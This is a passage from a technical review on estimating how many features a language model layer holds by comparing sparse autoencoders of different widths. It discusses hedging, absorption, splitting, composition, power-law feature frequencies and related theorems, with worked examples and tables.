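The figures probably overstate how well independent runs would agree. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs, and in two of them the latent has the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues varied the seed but fed every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this makes latents easier to match.

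### A checklist for comparing widths

- Hold fixed the model, the layer, the source of the data and the matching threshold. With an L1 penalty, add up the activations rather than averaging them over latents. Vary the seed and, if possible, the order of the data.
- Scale the training tokens with the width. A factor of 1.6 for each doubling is a reasonable minimum, while a factor of 2 keeps the average number of active inputs per latent constant at a given k. Choose L0 separately at each width, using the overlap score to rule out values that are too low.
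- Report the L0, training tokens, dead latents and matched count at every width, along with the matched count halfway through training. If the widest dictionaries gained many matches in the second half, train them for longer before estimating G.

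## How splitting, absorption and mixing distort the estimate

Even with a good sparsity setting and enough training, a dictionary may not learn one latent for each feature. When features tend to occur together, other directions can have a lower loss than the true ones. The lowest-loss directions depend on the dictionary's width, so the agreement curve can bend at widths unrelated to G. The table lists four ways this happens.

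| Distortion | What happens to the latents | Usual effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | A latent contains parts of features that have no latent of their own | Too low, if even the widest dictionary is narrower than G |
| Absorption | A general latent stays inactive where a more specific one has taken over its direction | Small, or too low with a false plateau if the general latent dies |
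| Splitting | Several specific latents replace a general one | Too high, and the curve may not level off |
| Composition | One latent represents a combination of independent features | Too high, with a false plateau once every combination has a latent |

### Pets, cats and dogs

Peng and colleagues use a small example to show how the best directions change with width. The features pet, cat and dog have directions at right angles to each other. Every input contains pet and either cat or dog, which appear equally often, and each feature present has strength 1. The table gives their best directions for one, two and three latents, and the resulting activity and error if no penalty shrinks the activations.

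| Latents | Directions | Active per input | Total activity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2·pet + cat + dog)/√6 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 3 | pet, cat and dog | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The single latent is active on every pet, but equally for cats and dogs. With two latents, cats and dogs have one each, and no latent is active on pets in general. With three, the general latent is back. The best cosines between the dictionaries are:

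- from one latent to two: (2 + 1)/(√6·√2) ≈ 0.87
- from two latents to three: 1/√2 ≈ 0.71
- from one latent to three: 2/√6 ≈ 0.82

Now suppose that a network has 300 such families, so G is 900, and that each dictionary divides its latents equally among them. We compare each dictionary with the next one, and the 900-latent dictionary with an 1,800-latent one that has also learned every feature.

| Width | MMCS | Matched at 0.7 | Matched at 0.8 | Matched at 0.9 |
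|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.87 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 600 | 0.71 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 900 | 1.00 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the matched count equals the width in every row, so the count gives no sign that the two narrower dictionaries contain only mixtures. A threshold of 0.8 rejects the mixtures of two features at width 600 but accepts the mixtures of three at width 300, and only 0.9 rejects both.

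The MMCS is misleading too. It drops from width 300 to width 600, as it should when the width passes the true number of features. A researcher who stopped at 600 might conclude that the network has about 300 features.

The last row also assumes that a dictionary with room for all 900 features will separate them, but nothing in this example would cause it to. The two mixed latents per family already reconstruct every input exactly, with less total activity than three separate latents would need. A dictionary of any width above 600 could therefore keep those 600 directions while the rest of its latents die. The matched count and the living count would then both level off at 600 and the MMCS would peak there, so all the signals would give the same estimate, which is a third too low.

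Separate latents for pet and cat reduce the error only if the two features' strengths vary independently. For an input with pet at 1 and cat at 0.5, the mixed latent leaves a squared error of at least 0.125, while separate latents can reconstruct the input exactly. The version of Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem that covers such hierarchies assumes that the strengths vary independently.

### Hedging below the true count

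The one-latent dictionary above is an example of hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) isolated the effect by training a dictionary with a single latent on data with two features at right angles. The more common feature was present on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often the other appeared with it.

| Relation | Other feature present when the common one is | Other feature present when the common one isn't | What the latent learned |
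|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The common feature only |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | The common feature plus about a quarter as much of the other |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | A mixture under a weak L1 penalty, the common feature only under a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | The common feature minus some of the other |

A latent mixes two features because representing both imperfectly gives a lower reconstruction error than representing one perfectly and ignoring the other. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help in the hierarchical case, because adding some of the specific feature to the latent never makes it active on more inputs. When each correlated feature had its own latent, the dictionary learned both correctly, whether the correlation was positive or negative.

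How much this lowers agreement depends on how many features leak in. If a latent contains a quarter as much of each of m other features as of its own, its cosine with its own feature is

1/√(1 + m/16)

That is 0.97 for one other feature, 0.89 for four and 0.71 for sixteen. General features with many related specific features therefore stop matching first. Hedging can produce the rise in agreement that Conjecture expected at dictionary widths below the true feature count.

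Comparing only neighbouring widths can hide hedging. Suppose a latent combines its true feature with a quarter of each of sixteen related features, and the next wider dictionary separates out four of them. The two versions of the latent have a cosine of 0.94 with each other, but their cosines with the true feature are only 0.71 and 0.76. Comparing each dictionary with the widest one available makes such errors easier to see.

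To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, then trained it and an unmodified copy further on the same text. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should change along that of the new one. They averaged this change over the old latents and subtracted the change along random directions.

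Across widths from 128 to 65,536 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, hedging was much stronger at 4,096 and below, but it was still above zero at the largest width. In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to represent CSS files, which control the styling of web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used to link such files.

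These results suggest that 65,536 latents are too few to represent every feature at that layer. The evidence is weak, though, because a new latent that merely splits an old one could shift the old latent's direction in much the same way.

### Absorption and the missing general latent

Unlike hedging, which occurs when a feature has no latent, absorption can occur even when every feature has one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of four latents on four features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, each latent learned one of them. They then made one of the rarer features occur only when the most common one was present. The common feature's latent kept the correct direction but stopped activating when that rarer feature was present, and the direction of the rarer feature's latent became the sum of both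 features.

They prove that absorption lowers the loss by considering dictionaries with different degrees of it, from δ = 0 (none) to δ = 1 (complete). When both features are present, the general latent activates at 1 − δ instead of 1. The specific latent's direction contains δ of the general feature, which makes up the difference, so the reconstruction is exact for every δ. If all directions have length one, the total activity on such an input is

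(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This total falls from 2 to 1.41 as absorption becomes complete. Their own version doesn't fix the length of the directions, so the total falls further, from 2 to 1.

Absorption of this kind leaves the number of directions at four, and two dictionaries with the same degree of absorption match perfectly. Agreement drops only if the degree differs between widths. The specific latent's cosine is 0.71 between a dictionary with no absorption and one with complete absorption, but 0.95 between one with half and one with complete absorption, which passes even a strict threshold.

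The count becomes too low if the general latent dies. In the pet example, every pet is a cat or a dog, so complete absorption leaves the pet latent with no inputs to fire on. Variation in the general feature's strength makes this less likely. When Chanin and colleagues varied it, the general latent usually stayed active on the shared inputs, at about 0.2 instead of 1.

Researchers looked for absorption in language models by checking whether latents detect the first letter of a word. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S". It activated on most such words but not on "short", which activated a different latent. The researchers trained a classifier to find the direction for "starts with S" and removed that direction from the "short" latent. Switching the latent off then no longer significantly affected the model's ability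 to name the first letter, so the latent had been carrying that information.

The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, showed some absorption. They consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly replaces it.

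However, a width comparison based on directions would barely detect the "short" case. That latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction, but its activation was about five times as strong as the main latent's, which compensated for the low cosine. Removing the component along the classifier's direction would leave the latent with a cosine of about 0.99 to its original direction.

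Matching latents by activation as well as direction would catch some absorption that matching by direction alone misses, but it requires running every dictionary on the same inputs. In the four-feature example, the general feature is present on 25% of inputs, and its latent doesn't activate on the 5% of inputs where the specific feature is also present. The latent's direction still has a cosine of 1 with the true feature, but the correlation between their activations is 0.87.

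### Splitting above the true count

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023. In their example, a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* gives another example in its comments, a weekday latent in a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 latents. A dictionary of 49,152 had separate latents for individual days and some for several days. The original latent's direction was close to the average of the single-day latents' directions.

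If the seven day directions have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, their average has a cosine of about 0.81 with each of them. The weekday latent would therefore match every day at a threshold of 0.7, but one-to-one matching would pair it with only one. If all seven directions also appear in an even wider dictionary, comparing the two wide dictionaries gives seven matches, whereas the comparison with the narrow dictionary gave one.

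The effect of splitting on the estimate depends on whether separate runs split features in the same way. Suppose G is 500 and every sufficiently wide dictionary splits the same 100 features into three pieces each. The dictionaries then share 400 + 300 = 700 directions, and the matched count levels off 40% too high. If each doubling of the width splits more features, the count keeps rising. But if every run splits the features differently, most of the pieces have no match, so they lower the MMCS without adding much to the matched count.

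Whether seven is too many features to count for the days of the week also depends on what the network uses, which may be the individual days, the general category or both. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes this point about punctuation, where a dictionary may have latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the general category is what affects the network's behaviour. Agreement between dictionaries doesn't show whether the network uses the specific features, the general one or both.

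Some splits are easy to recognise. At layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, one dictionary had separate latents for words that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". Chanin and colleagues detected these splits by training a classifier on one latent, then on two, and so on. If an extra latent clearly improved the classifier, they took this as a sign that the feature had split. They found more splitting and more absorption in dictionaries with fewer active latents. A researcher could use the same test to correct a count, but only for features that someone has already labelled.

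### Colours and shapes

Splitting divides one feature into several latents, while composition joins several features in one latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates composition with a network that represents six features, three colours and three shapes. Each input has one colour and one shape. A larger dictionary might instead have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

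If the features are at right angles and have strength 1, both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. Each input activates two of the six separate latents but only one of the nine combined latents, so total activity is lower with the combined latents, as in the pets example. Any L1 penalty weak enough to leave the latents active therefore gives the combined latents a lower loss. A TopK dictionary with k = 1 can reconstruct every input exactly only if it uses the nine combined latents.

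The features here are independent, so composition, unlike hedging, doesn't require correlated features. Leask and colleagues cite several earlier works that predicted composition, including the 2024 forum post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* by Anders, Neo and colleagues.

| Comparison | MMCS | Matched at 0.7 | Matched at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 separate latents with 9 combinations | 0.71 | 6 | 0 |
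| 9 combinations with a wider dictionary that has the same 9 | 1.00 | 9 | 9 |

The curve levels off at nine, 50% above the true count of six, and raising the threshold doesn't help because the combinations match each other exactly. The error grows quickly with the number of values. Ten colours and ten shapes are 20 features but make 100 combinations, and adding ten sizes gives 30 features and 1,000 combinations. A dictionary might also contain latents for both individual features and combinations. In their paper on hedging, Chanin and colleagues cite work by Till on dictionaries that may add a "red triangle" latent to those for "red" and "triangle". If a dictionary had latents for all six features and all nine combinations, the count would be 15.

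Composition has less advantage when the features vary in strength. If an input has blue at 1 and square at 0.5, a combined latent leaves a squared error of at least 0.125, as with pet and cat. Separate latents have the lower loss on this input unless the penalty weight λ is above about 0.36. A plateau made of combinations is therefore most likely when the penalty is strong or k is small.

### New latents and restatements of old ones

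Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to find out what a larger dictionary adds. They insert one of its latents into a smaller dictionary and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

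Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they classify each latent in the larger dictionary by its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller one. For GPT-2, they call a latent new if that similarity is below 0.7 and a restatement if it is above. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier version of this work, gives the numbers for dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents.

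| Latents in the dictionary of 1,536 | Number | Error fell when added | Error rose when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| New (best cosine up to 0.7) | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Restatements (above 0.7) | 879 | 281 | 598 |

The cosine identifies new information fairly well, since 96% of the latents it classed as new reduced the error. It is less reliable for restatements, since about a third of the latents it classed as restatements also reduced the error. Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so the threshold doesn't carry over between models.

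The 879 restatements have only 768 possible counterparts in the smaller dictionary, so at least 111 must share a counterpart with another restatement. Counting every match above the threshold would include these extra latents, while one-to-one matching leaves them out. But they can still match their own counterparts in later comparisons with even wider dictionaries.

Some restatements were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests composition rather than splitting. To investigate this, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. About four latents were active for each direction. The second autoencoder broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and words starting with a capital E. Many of the parts resembled latents from an ordinary dictionary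 with 3,072 latents.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that smaller dictionaries are incomplete and that latents in larger ones are often combinations of simpler features, so no single width gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. If so, there is no correct width for the method to find. The paper recommends trying several widths and choosing the one that best suits the task.

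The experiments better support the weaker conclusion that none of the trained dictionaries was such a list. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the wide dictionary's 49,152 directions, so much of that dictionary was not a combination of these parts. Chance also adds to the number of latents that appear new. Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of them.

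Sparsity is another possible explanation. Leask and colleagues widened their GPT-2 dictionaries 128-fold, from 768 to 98,304 latents, but L0 rose only from 35 to 44. If 44 active latents are too few, the wide dictionaries would have had to combine features to reconstruct the activations well.

### Do general features return?

Peng and colleagues argue that splitting is temporary. In the pet example, the general latent disappears when the dictionary has two latents and returns when it has three. They predict the same for real dictionaries if enough latents can be active at once.

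They tested this on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. For Google's gemini-embedding-2, they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and looked for latents that detect the first letters of single words. At each width, they chose the latent that best identified words starting with "a". For each of four longer prefixes, the table shows the share of words with that prefix on which this latent was active.

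| Width | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents covered most of the words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". At width 131,072, those prefixes still had their own latents, but a general latent for "a" was also active on nearly all the words. Several other letters showed the same dip and recovery. The latents for different prefixes starting with "a" also became more distinct in direction, with their median cosine falling from 0.14 at width 32,768 to 0.01 at width 131,072.

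But k increased along with the width, so the table doesn't show which change brought the general latent back. When Peng and colleagues repeated the test with k = 128 at every width they tried, the dip disappeared. They suggest that too few active latents may be the main cause of splitting. They fixed k only at 128, so the test doesn't show whether the general latent would also return in a wide dictionary with k = 32.

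This is encouraging for width comparisons, but it also shows how a poor choice of k could mislead them. If k is too low at middle widths, general latents disappear there and return at larger widths, so the MMCS can fall and rise again before the dictionary reaches G. A fall in the MMCS is therefore more reliable evidence if it also occurs with a higher k.

The same experiment shows that a threshold of 0.7 is too lenient for real dictionaries. Peng and colleagues describe the directions at width 2,048 as sums of directions from the widest dictionary. The "ab" latent, for example, is about 0.85 of the wide "ab" direction plus 0.36 of the "a" direction. The cosine between the two "ab" latents is therefore about 0.85, because the wide directions are nearly at right angles. It is about 0.84 for "ap" and 0.79 for "as". All three mixtures would count as matches at 0.7, and two would still match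 at 0.8.

Comparing directions can also be too strict a test of whether two latents represent the same feature. If the cat feature never occurs without the pet feature, a dictionary can tilt the cat direction away from pet and activate the pet latent more strongly to compensate. Both latents are still active on exactly the right inputs, and the reconstruction is unchanged. TopK dictionaries don't penalize the stronger activation, so two runs can learn different directions for the same features.

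Peng and colleagues simulated 3,072 features in 1,024 families, each with one general feature and two specific ones, and trained TopK dictionaries with the correct k. They counted a latent as persistent if it had a match above 0.8 in every larger dictionary. The persistent share rose from 62% at width 128 to 92% at width 2,048 when latents were matched by direction, but was between 92% and 99% at every width when they were matched by activation. Comparing only directions in this hierarchical data would have made the narrow dictionaries look much less reliable than they were.

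The evidence for returning features is limited because it comes from embedding models rather than the internal layers of a language model, and because letter prefixes form an unusually tidy hierarchy. The widest dictionary stands in for the true features, so the comparison would miss any mixtures it contains. Peng and colleagues also had 256 times as many latents to choose from in the widest dictionary as in the narrowest when picking the best one for a label, although they scored the chosen latents on separate test words.

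### Nested dictionaries

Researchers use Matryoshka dictionaries, which are nested, to prevent absorption. Each level, such as the first 128 latents or the first 512, has to reconstruct the activations on its own. A general latent in an inner level can't leave gaps for specific latents to fill, because those latents aren't available at that level.

Chanin and colleagues point out that each inner level of a Matryoshka dictionary acts like a narrow dictionary, so it hedges. Absorption subtracts specific features from the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds them, so the researchers tried to balance the two by changing the weight of the inner levels in the loss. On artificial data with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2b, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 for each step inward did better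 on several benchmarks than either an ordinary dictionary or a standard Matryoshka one. The researchers don't expect a single setting to remove both problems for every feature.

Better latents don't necessarily give a better count, because the count also depends on the level sizes the researcher chooses. In the network with 300 pet families, an inner level of 300 latents would learn the mixture (2·pet + cat + dog)/√6 for each family. The outer level could then correct the reconstruction exactly with two more latents per family, (cat − dog)/√2 and (dog − cat)/√2. The total would be 900, which is the true count, although none of the directions would be a true feature. With an inner level of 600, the mixtures pet + cat and pet + dog would reconstruct everything, so the outer level would add nothing and the network would appear to have 600 features.

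Dictionaries with the same inner levels may also agree because they share constraints. If dictionaries of 32,768 and 65,536 latents both have an inner level of 8,192, the latents in that level, a quarter of the smaller dictionary, have to meet the same requirements in both and may hedge in the same way. Chanin and colleagues compared the quality of Matryoshka latents at a single total width, so their results show that nesting can improve the features, but not that it improves the estimate of G.

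## Rare and continuous features: when the curve may never flatten

Splitting, absorption and mixing can distort the estimate even when a network has a modest number of features. A more basic problem arises if G is infinite or far larger than any dictionary a researcher can train. Every dictionary compared is then too narrow, so the matched count never plateaus. *SynthSAEBench* assumes that dictionaries for language models are always narrower than the true number of features, and therefore recommends training dictionaries with fewer latents than its data have features. No one has proved or ruled out this assumption.

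### A long list of rare features

Some words are thousands of times more common than others, and the frequencies of features are probably just as uneven. The usual model is a power law. If we rank the features from the most common to the rarest, the frequency of feature i is

pᵢ = p₁·i^(−α)

A larger α means a faster fall. At α = 1.6, doubling the rank divides the frequency by about 3.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) work out what a dictionary should learn in the simplest case, where each feature is either absent or present at strength 1 and all the feature directions are at right angles. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs, while a feature with its own latent adds only the sparsity penalty λ. If feature i occurs with probability pᵢ, giving it a latent lowers the expected loss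 by pᵢ(1 − λ). The best dictionary of width J therefore gives one latent to each of the J most common features.

Doubling a dictionary's width from J to 2J adds the next J features on the list, so the matched count equals J for every J until the list of features runs out. Until then, the count measures how far down the list the dictionaries have reached, but not how long the list is.

Good coverage of the activations doesn't show that few features remain to be found either, because a dictionary could represent nearly every feature occurrence and still lack infinitely many features. In an infinite list with α = 1.6, the features beyond the 4,096th account for only about 0.5% of all occurrences, and those beyond the 131,072nd for about 0.06%.

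### What the recovery theorem guarantees

Real dictionaries don't have to follow this ideal, because mixing features may lower their loss. Peng and colleagues prove that a narrow dictionary must still contain the most common features under certain conditions. Their theorem guarantees that a dictionary of width J recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C·(p_{J+1} + p_{J+2} + … + p_G)

In words, the feature must be more than C times as common as all the features beyond the J-th combined, where C is a constant. A feature is recovered if some latent has nearly the same direction and activates on nearly the same inputs. C depends on how close this match has to be, but not on J or G.

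The theorem assumes that exactly K features are active on each input, that the dictionary may use K latents, and that the dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It also assumes that any two features sometimes occur apart and that the strengths of the active features vary freely.

The proof starts with a dictionary containing the J most common features, whose error is at most K times the sum on the right. A well-trained dictionary can't do much worse, so it must reconstruct most common combinations of features accurately. Peng and colleagues show that for each of these combinations, some K latents must span nearly the same subspace as the K features. The overlaps between these subspaces then identify single features. For example, if one plane contains tennis and Nadal and another contains tennis and England, the planes meet only along the direction for tennis,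 so the two sets of latents must share a latent that points in that direction.

Under a power law with α above 1, the sum beyond J is roughly p₁·J^(1−α)/(α − 1). Putting this into the condition and solving for i shows that the theorem covers the most common features up to a rank of about

constant × J^(1−1/α)

The table leaves out the constant.

| α | J = 4,096 | J = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 | 7 |
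| 1.6 | 23 | 83 |
| 2.0 | 64 | 362 |
| 2.4 | 128 | 967 |

At α = 1.6, a dictionary 32 times as wide has only 3.7 times as many guaranteed features, so their share of the latents falls from about 0.6% to 0.06%.

The guarantee is weaker still because the proof requires a constant C above 10¹⁵ when K = 8. With a C that large and an endless list of features at α = 1.6, even the most common feature isn't guaranteed until the width passes 10²⁵. A better proof might need a far smaller constant, but for now the theorem supports only the qualitative claim that common features come first and can't be used to make predictions about existing dictionaries.

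Peng and colleagues' simulations are much more encouraging. They used 4,096 random feature directions in 512 dimensions, with exactly 8 active on each input and the chance of drawing a feature falling with its rank. They then trained TopK dictionaries with the correct k at widths from 128 to 4,096. At α = 1.6, between 93.6% and 96.1% of the latents at each smaller width had a match in every larger dictionary, judged by activation at a threshold of 0.8. At width 2,048, that is more than 1,900 latents, while the formula without its constant gives 17. Peng and colleagues suggest that the bound is loose because it covers any dictionary with a low enough loss and does not use the structure of the best ones.

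These simulations also show why a rising curve is weak evidence about G. The number of persistent latents was about 95% of the width from 128 to 2,048, so it grew almost linearly. A researcher who stopped at 2,048 would have had no sign that the list of features ended at 4,096. Rare features in text are also unlikely to occur as often as those in the simulations, where, by a rough calculation, even the rarest occurred more than 10,000 times in the billion training examples.

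### How steep is the fall in real networks?

Nobody knows α for a language model. Michaud and colleagues measured how often latents activate in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most common latent, activation frequency fell with an exponent of 0.74 in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and 0.57 in one of about 32,000.

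They took these figures as estimates of α, but they define the exponent as 1 + α, so their reading would require measured exponents of about 1.5 to 1.7. At face value, the measured exponent is below 1, and the recovery theorem then guarantees almost nothing unless the dictionary's width is close to G, because the rare features together outweigh any single common one.

A power law with an exponent below 1 can't continue forever. The frequencies of all features add up to the average number active on one input, and with an exponent below 1 this sum grows without limit as the list gets longer. Suppose the frequency of feature i is 0.5·i^(−0.7) and an average of 200 features are active. The sum reaches 200 at about 9 million features, so by then either the list must end or the frequencies must start to fall more steeply. The list could still be endless if they fall steeply enough, so this doesn't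 prove that G is finite.

Latents may also differ from features in frequency, since splitting, absorption and composition change how often a latent activates. As an alternative, Michaud and colleagues consider how quickly language models improve with size. If each improvement comes from learning the next most common feature, published results imply exponents of 1.07 to 1.34. They call this highly speculative.

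### What the uniqueness theorem assumes

A model can have a definite set of features even if that set is large. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem shows that no dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly can use fewer than K directions at a time, and that any such dictionary with the same G and K must contain the same directions. Such a dictionary with fewer than G directions needs at least 2K on some input.

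For almost any choice of directions, they prove a stronger bound for dictionaries that have more directions than the space has dimensions. In d dimensions, a dictionary of width J below G needs at least

1 + (d − 1)·(G − J)/G

active directions on some input. In 512 dimensions, a dictionary 10% too narrow would need at least 53, even if the true K were 8. Exact reconstruction with few active latents is therefore very hard for a dictionary that is too narrow.

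The assumptions are demanding, however. They require that no combination of up to 2K feature directions comes close to cancelling out. Each set of K features must also occur without any others, at strengths varied enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the resulting activations. With 4,096 features and K = 8, there are about 2 × 10²⁴ such sets, each needing infinitely many inputs, and many of them contain features that no text would combine.

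Trained dictionaries never reconstruct activations exactly. The theorem also assumes that G is finite, so it can't be evidence that the list of features ends. Peng and colleagues point out that a sceptic might see a conclusion this strong as a reason to doubt that such features exist.

### Curves and surfaces

The list could also be endless because some features, such as the day of the year or the hue of a colour, may lie along curves rather than single directions. A surface could represent two or more such quantities at once. Researchers call these curves and surfaces feature manifolds. A dictionary can cover a curve with a few widely spaced directions or many closely spaced ones.

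Suppose points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the dictionary's directions are evenly spaced, and each point is an exact sum of its two nearest directions. The average total activity is then as follows.

| Latents on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Average total activity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 |

Every row has zero reconstruction error, but an L1 penalty favours more latents. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU dictionaries on such a circle, the loss kept falling slowly until the dictionaries had dozens of latents.

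Directions that tile a circular feature could also pass the agreement test. If one dictionary has 8 directions evenly spaced around the circle and a wider one has 24, each of the 8 is within 7.5 degrees of one of the 24, which gives a cosine of at least 0.99. The 24 would match a still finer set just as well. A single circular feature could therefore add 8 to the matched count at one width and 24 at the next.

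#### When tiling takes up the extra width

Michaud and colleagues adapted a model by Ari Brill to work out how a dictionary should divide its latents among features. If n latents on a feature reduce its loss to n^(−β), then a few latents are enough when β is large, but extra latents keep helping a little when β is small.

If feature i has nᵢ latents, one more lowers the total loss by about

pᵢ·β·nᵢ^(−1−β)

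The best division makes this gain equal for all features, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would help. Solving for nᵢ, with frequencies that fall as i^(−α), gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−α/(1+β))

The outcome depends on whether β is larger than α − 1. If it is, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width. If β is smaller, the most common features take a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary gets, and the number of features found grows only as

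J^((1+β)/α)

For α = 1.6 and β = 0.05, that is about J^0.66. The most common feature alone uses about 40% of the latents. A dictionary of 100,000 latents covers only about 1,000 features, and one with a million latents covers about 4,700.

A single continuous feature can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was continuous and feature frequencies fell with an exponent of 1.5. When β was small enough, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

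#### Does tiling happen in practice?

The value of β depends on the shape. For hollow spheres in 6 to 8 dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this case more realistic because features in real networks vary in strength, and they say it is probably the strongest argument against a tiling problem.

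The encoder is a likely reason for the difference. To activate only within 15 degrees of its direction at strength 1, a ReLU latent needs a threshold just below its maximum pre-activation at that strength. The latent then works as a narrow tile only at strength 1, because it would never activate at strength 0.5 and would activate up to about 61 degrees away at strength 2.

This protection may not extend to TopK dictionaries. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU, which compare activations with fixed thresholds. TopK only ranks them, so when a feature is active alone, doubling its strength doesn't change which latent ranks highest. If k is too small to give the shape a full set of axes, finer tiles would keep lowering the error at every strength.

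Latents that tile a shape should have very close neighbours in the same dictionary, which is easy to check. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined, which had about 262,000 latents, each of these neighbours was dead. Many of the living latents in these pairs activated on single digits or letters, so they wonder whether the dictionary had begun to tile a shape during training and one latent in each pair then died. In a dictionary for the image model Inception-v1, a sizeable share of latents had very close neighbours, but these may be duplicates.

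#### The case for ordinary features

Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary features can produce a curve in activation space if they occur together in a regular pattern, so a curve doesn't require a continuous feature. For example, if the latent for March fades out over the same days that the latent for April fades in, the activations trace a path from March to April.

They tested this on gemini-embedding-2, using their dictionary of 131,072 latents. They embedded all 366 dates, such as "February 29", and kept only the activations of twelve latents related to months. A principal component analysis of these activations recovered a curved shape like that of the full embeddings. The same analysis with eight colour latents also recovered this kind of shape for 374 strongly coloured hex codes. The analysis ignored the latents' directions, so the shapes came only from which latents were active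 together and how strongly.

This shows that a short list of latents can reproduce a curve, but it doesn't show that the network's own features are separate. A dictionary tiling a circle would also learn twelve overlapping latents around the year. Peng and colleagues also chose the latents and the range of colours after looking at the data. A stronger test would track the date latents as the dictionary gets wider. If their number stays near twelve, they behave like ordinary features. If it keeps growing and neighbouring latents move closer together, the dictionary is probably tiling.

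### How many features a layer can hold

Since experiments may never find every feature, a researcher might try to calculate G from the size of the layer. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove bounds on how many features fit into d dimensions if at most k are active at once. They require that a linear readout, meaning one inner product per feature, recovers every feature's value to within an error ε for every possible combination of active features.

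They show that m features need at least a constant times (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, and that a number proportional to k²·log m is enough. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Decoders that search for the sparsest explanation need far fewer dimensions, only about k·log(m/k).

The sufficient number comes from random directions. If no two have a cosine above ε/k, then k active features can disturb a reading by at most ε in total. With the constants from their proof, the number of features this guarantees is about

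m = e^(d·ε²/(4k²))

For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and an allowed error of 0.5, the results are:

| Active at once | Guaranteed features |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 | 9 million |
| 8 | 55 |

With 8 active features, the guarantee is worse than using 4,096 perpendicular directions. It is strict because it covers the worst case, in which all the interference adds up, but typically much of it cancels. With 50 active features of strength 1 in random directions, a reading in 4,096 dimensions is usually off by only about 0.11. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b would overlap about as much as the benchmark's 16,384 features do in 768 dimensions.

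The number of features a model can store depends heavily on what counts as reading a feature. Shi and colleagues warn that bounds that seem to conflict often assume different decoders, distributions of feature values or permitted errors. Their example stores two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly on average, while any linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each. Garg and colleagues instead require accuracy on every combination of features, not just on average, so they find that adding a ReLU and an offset hardly raises the capacity.

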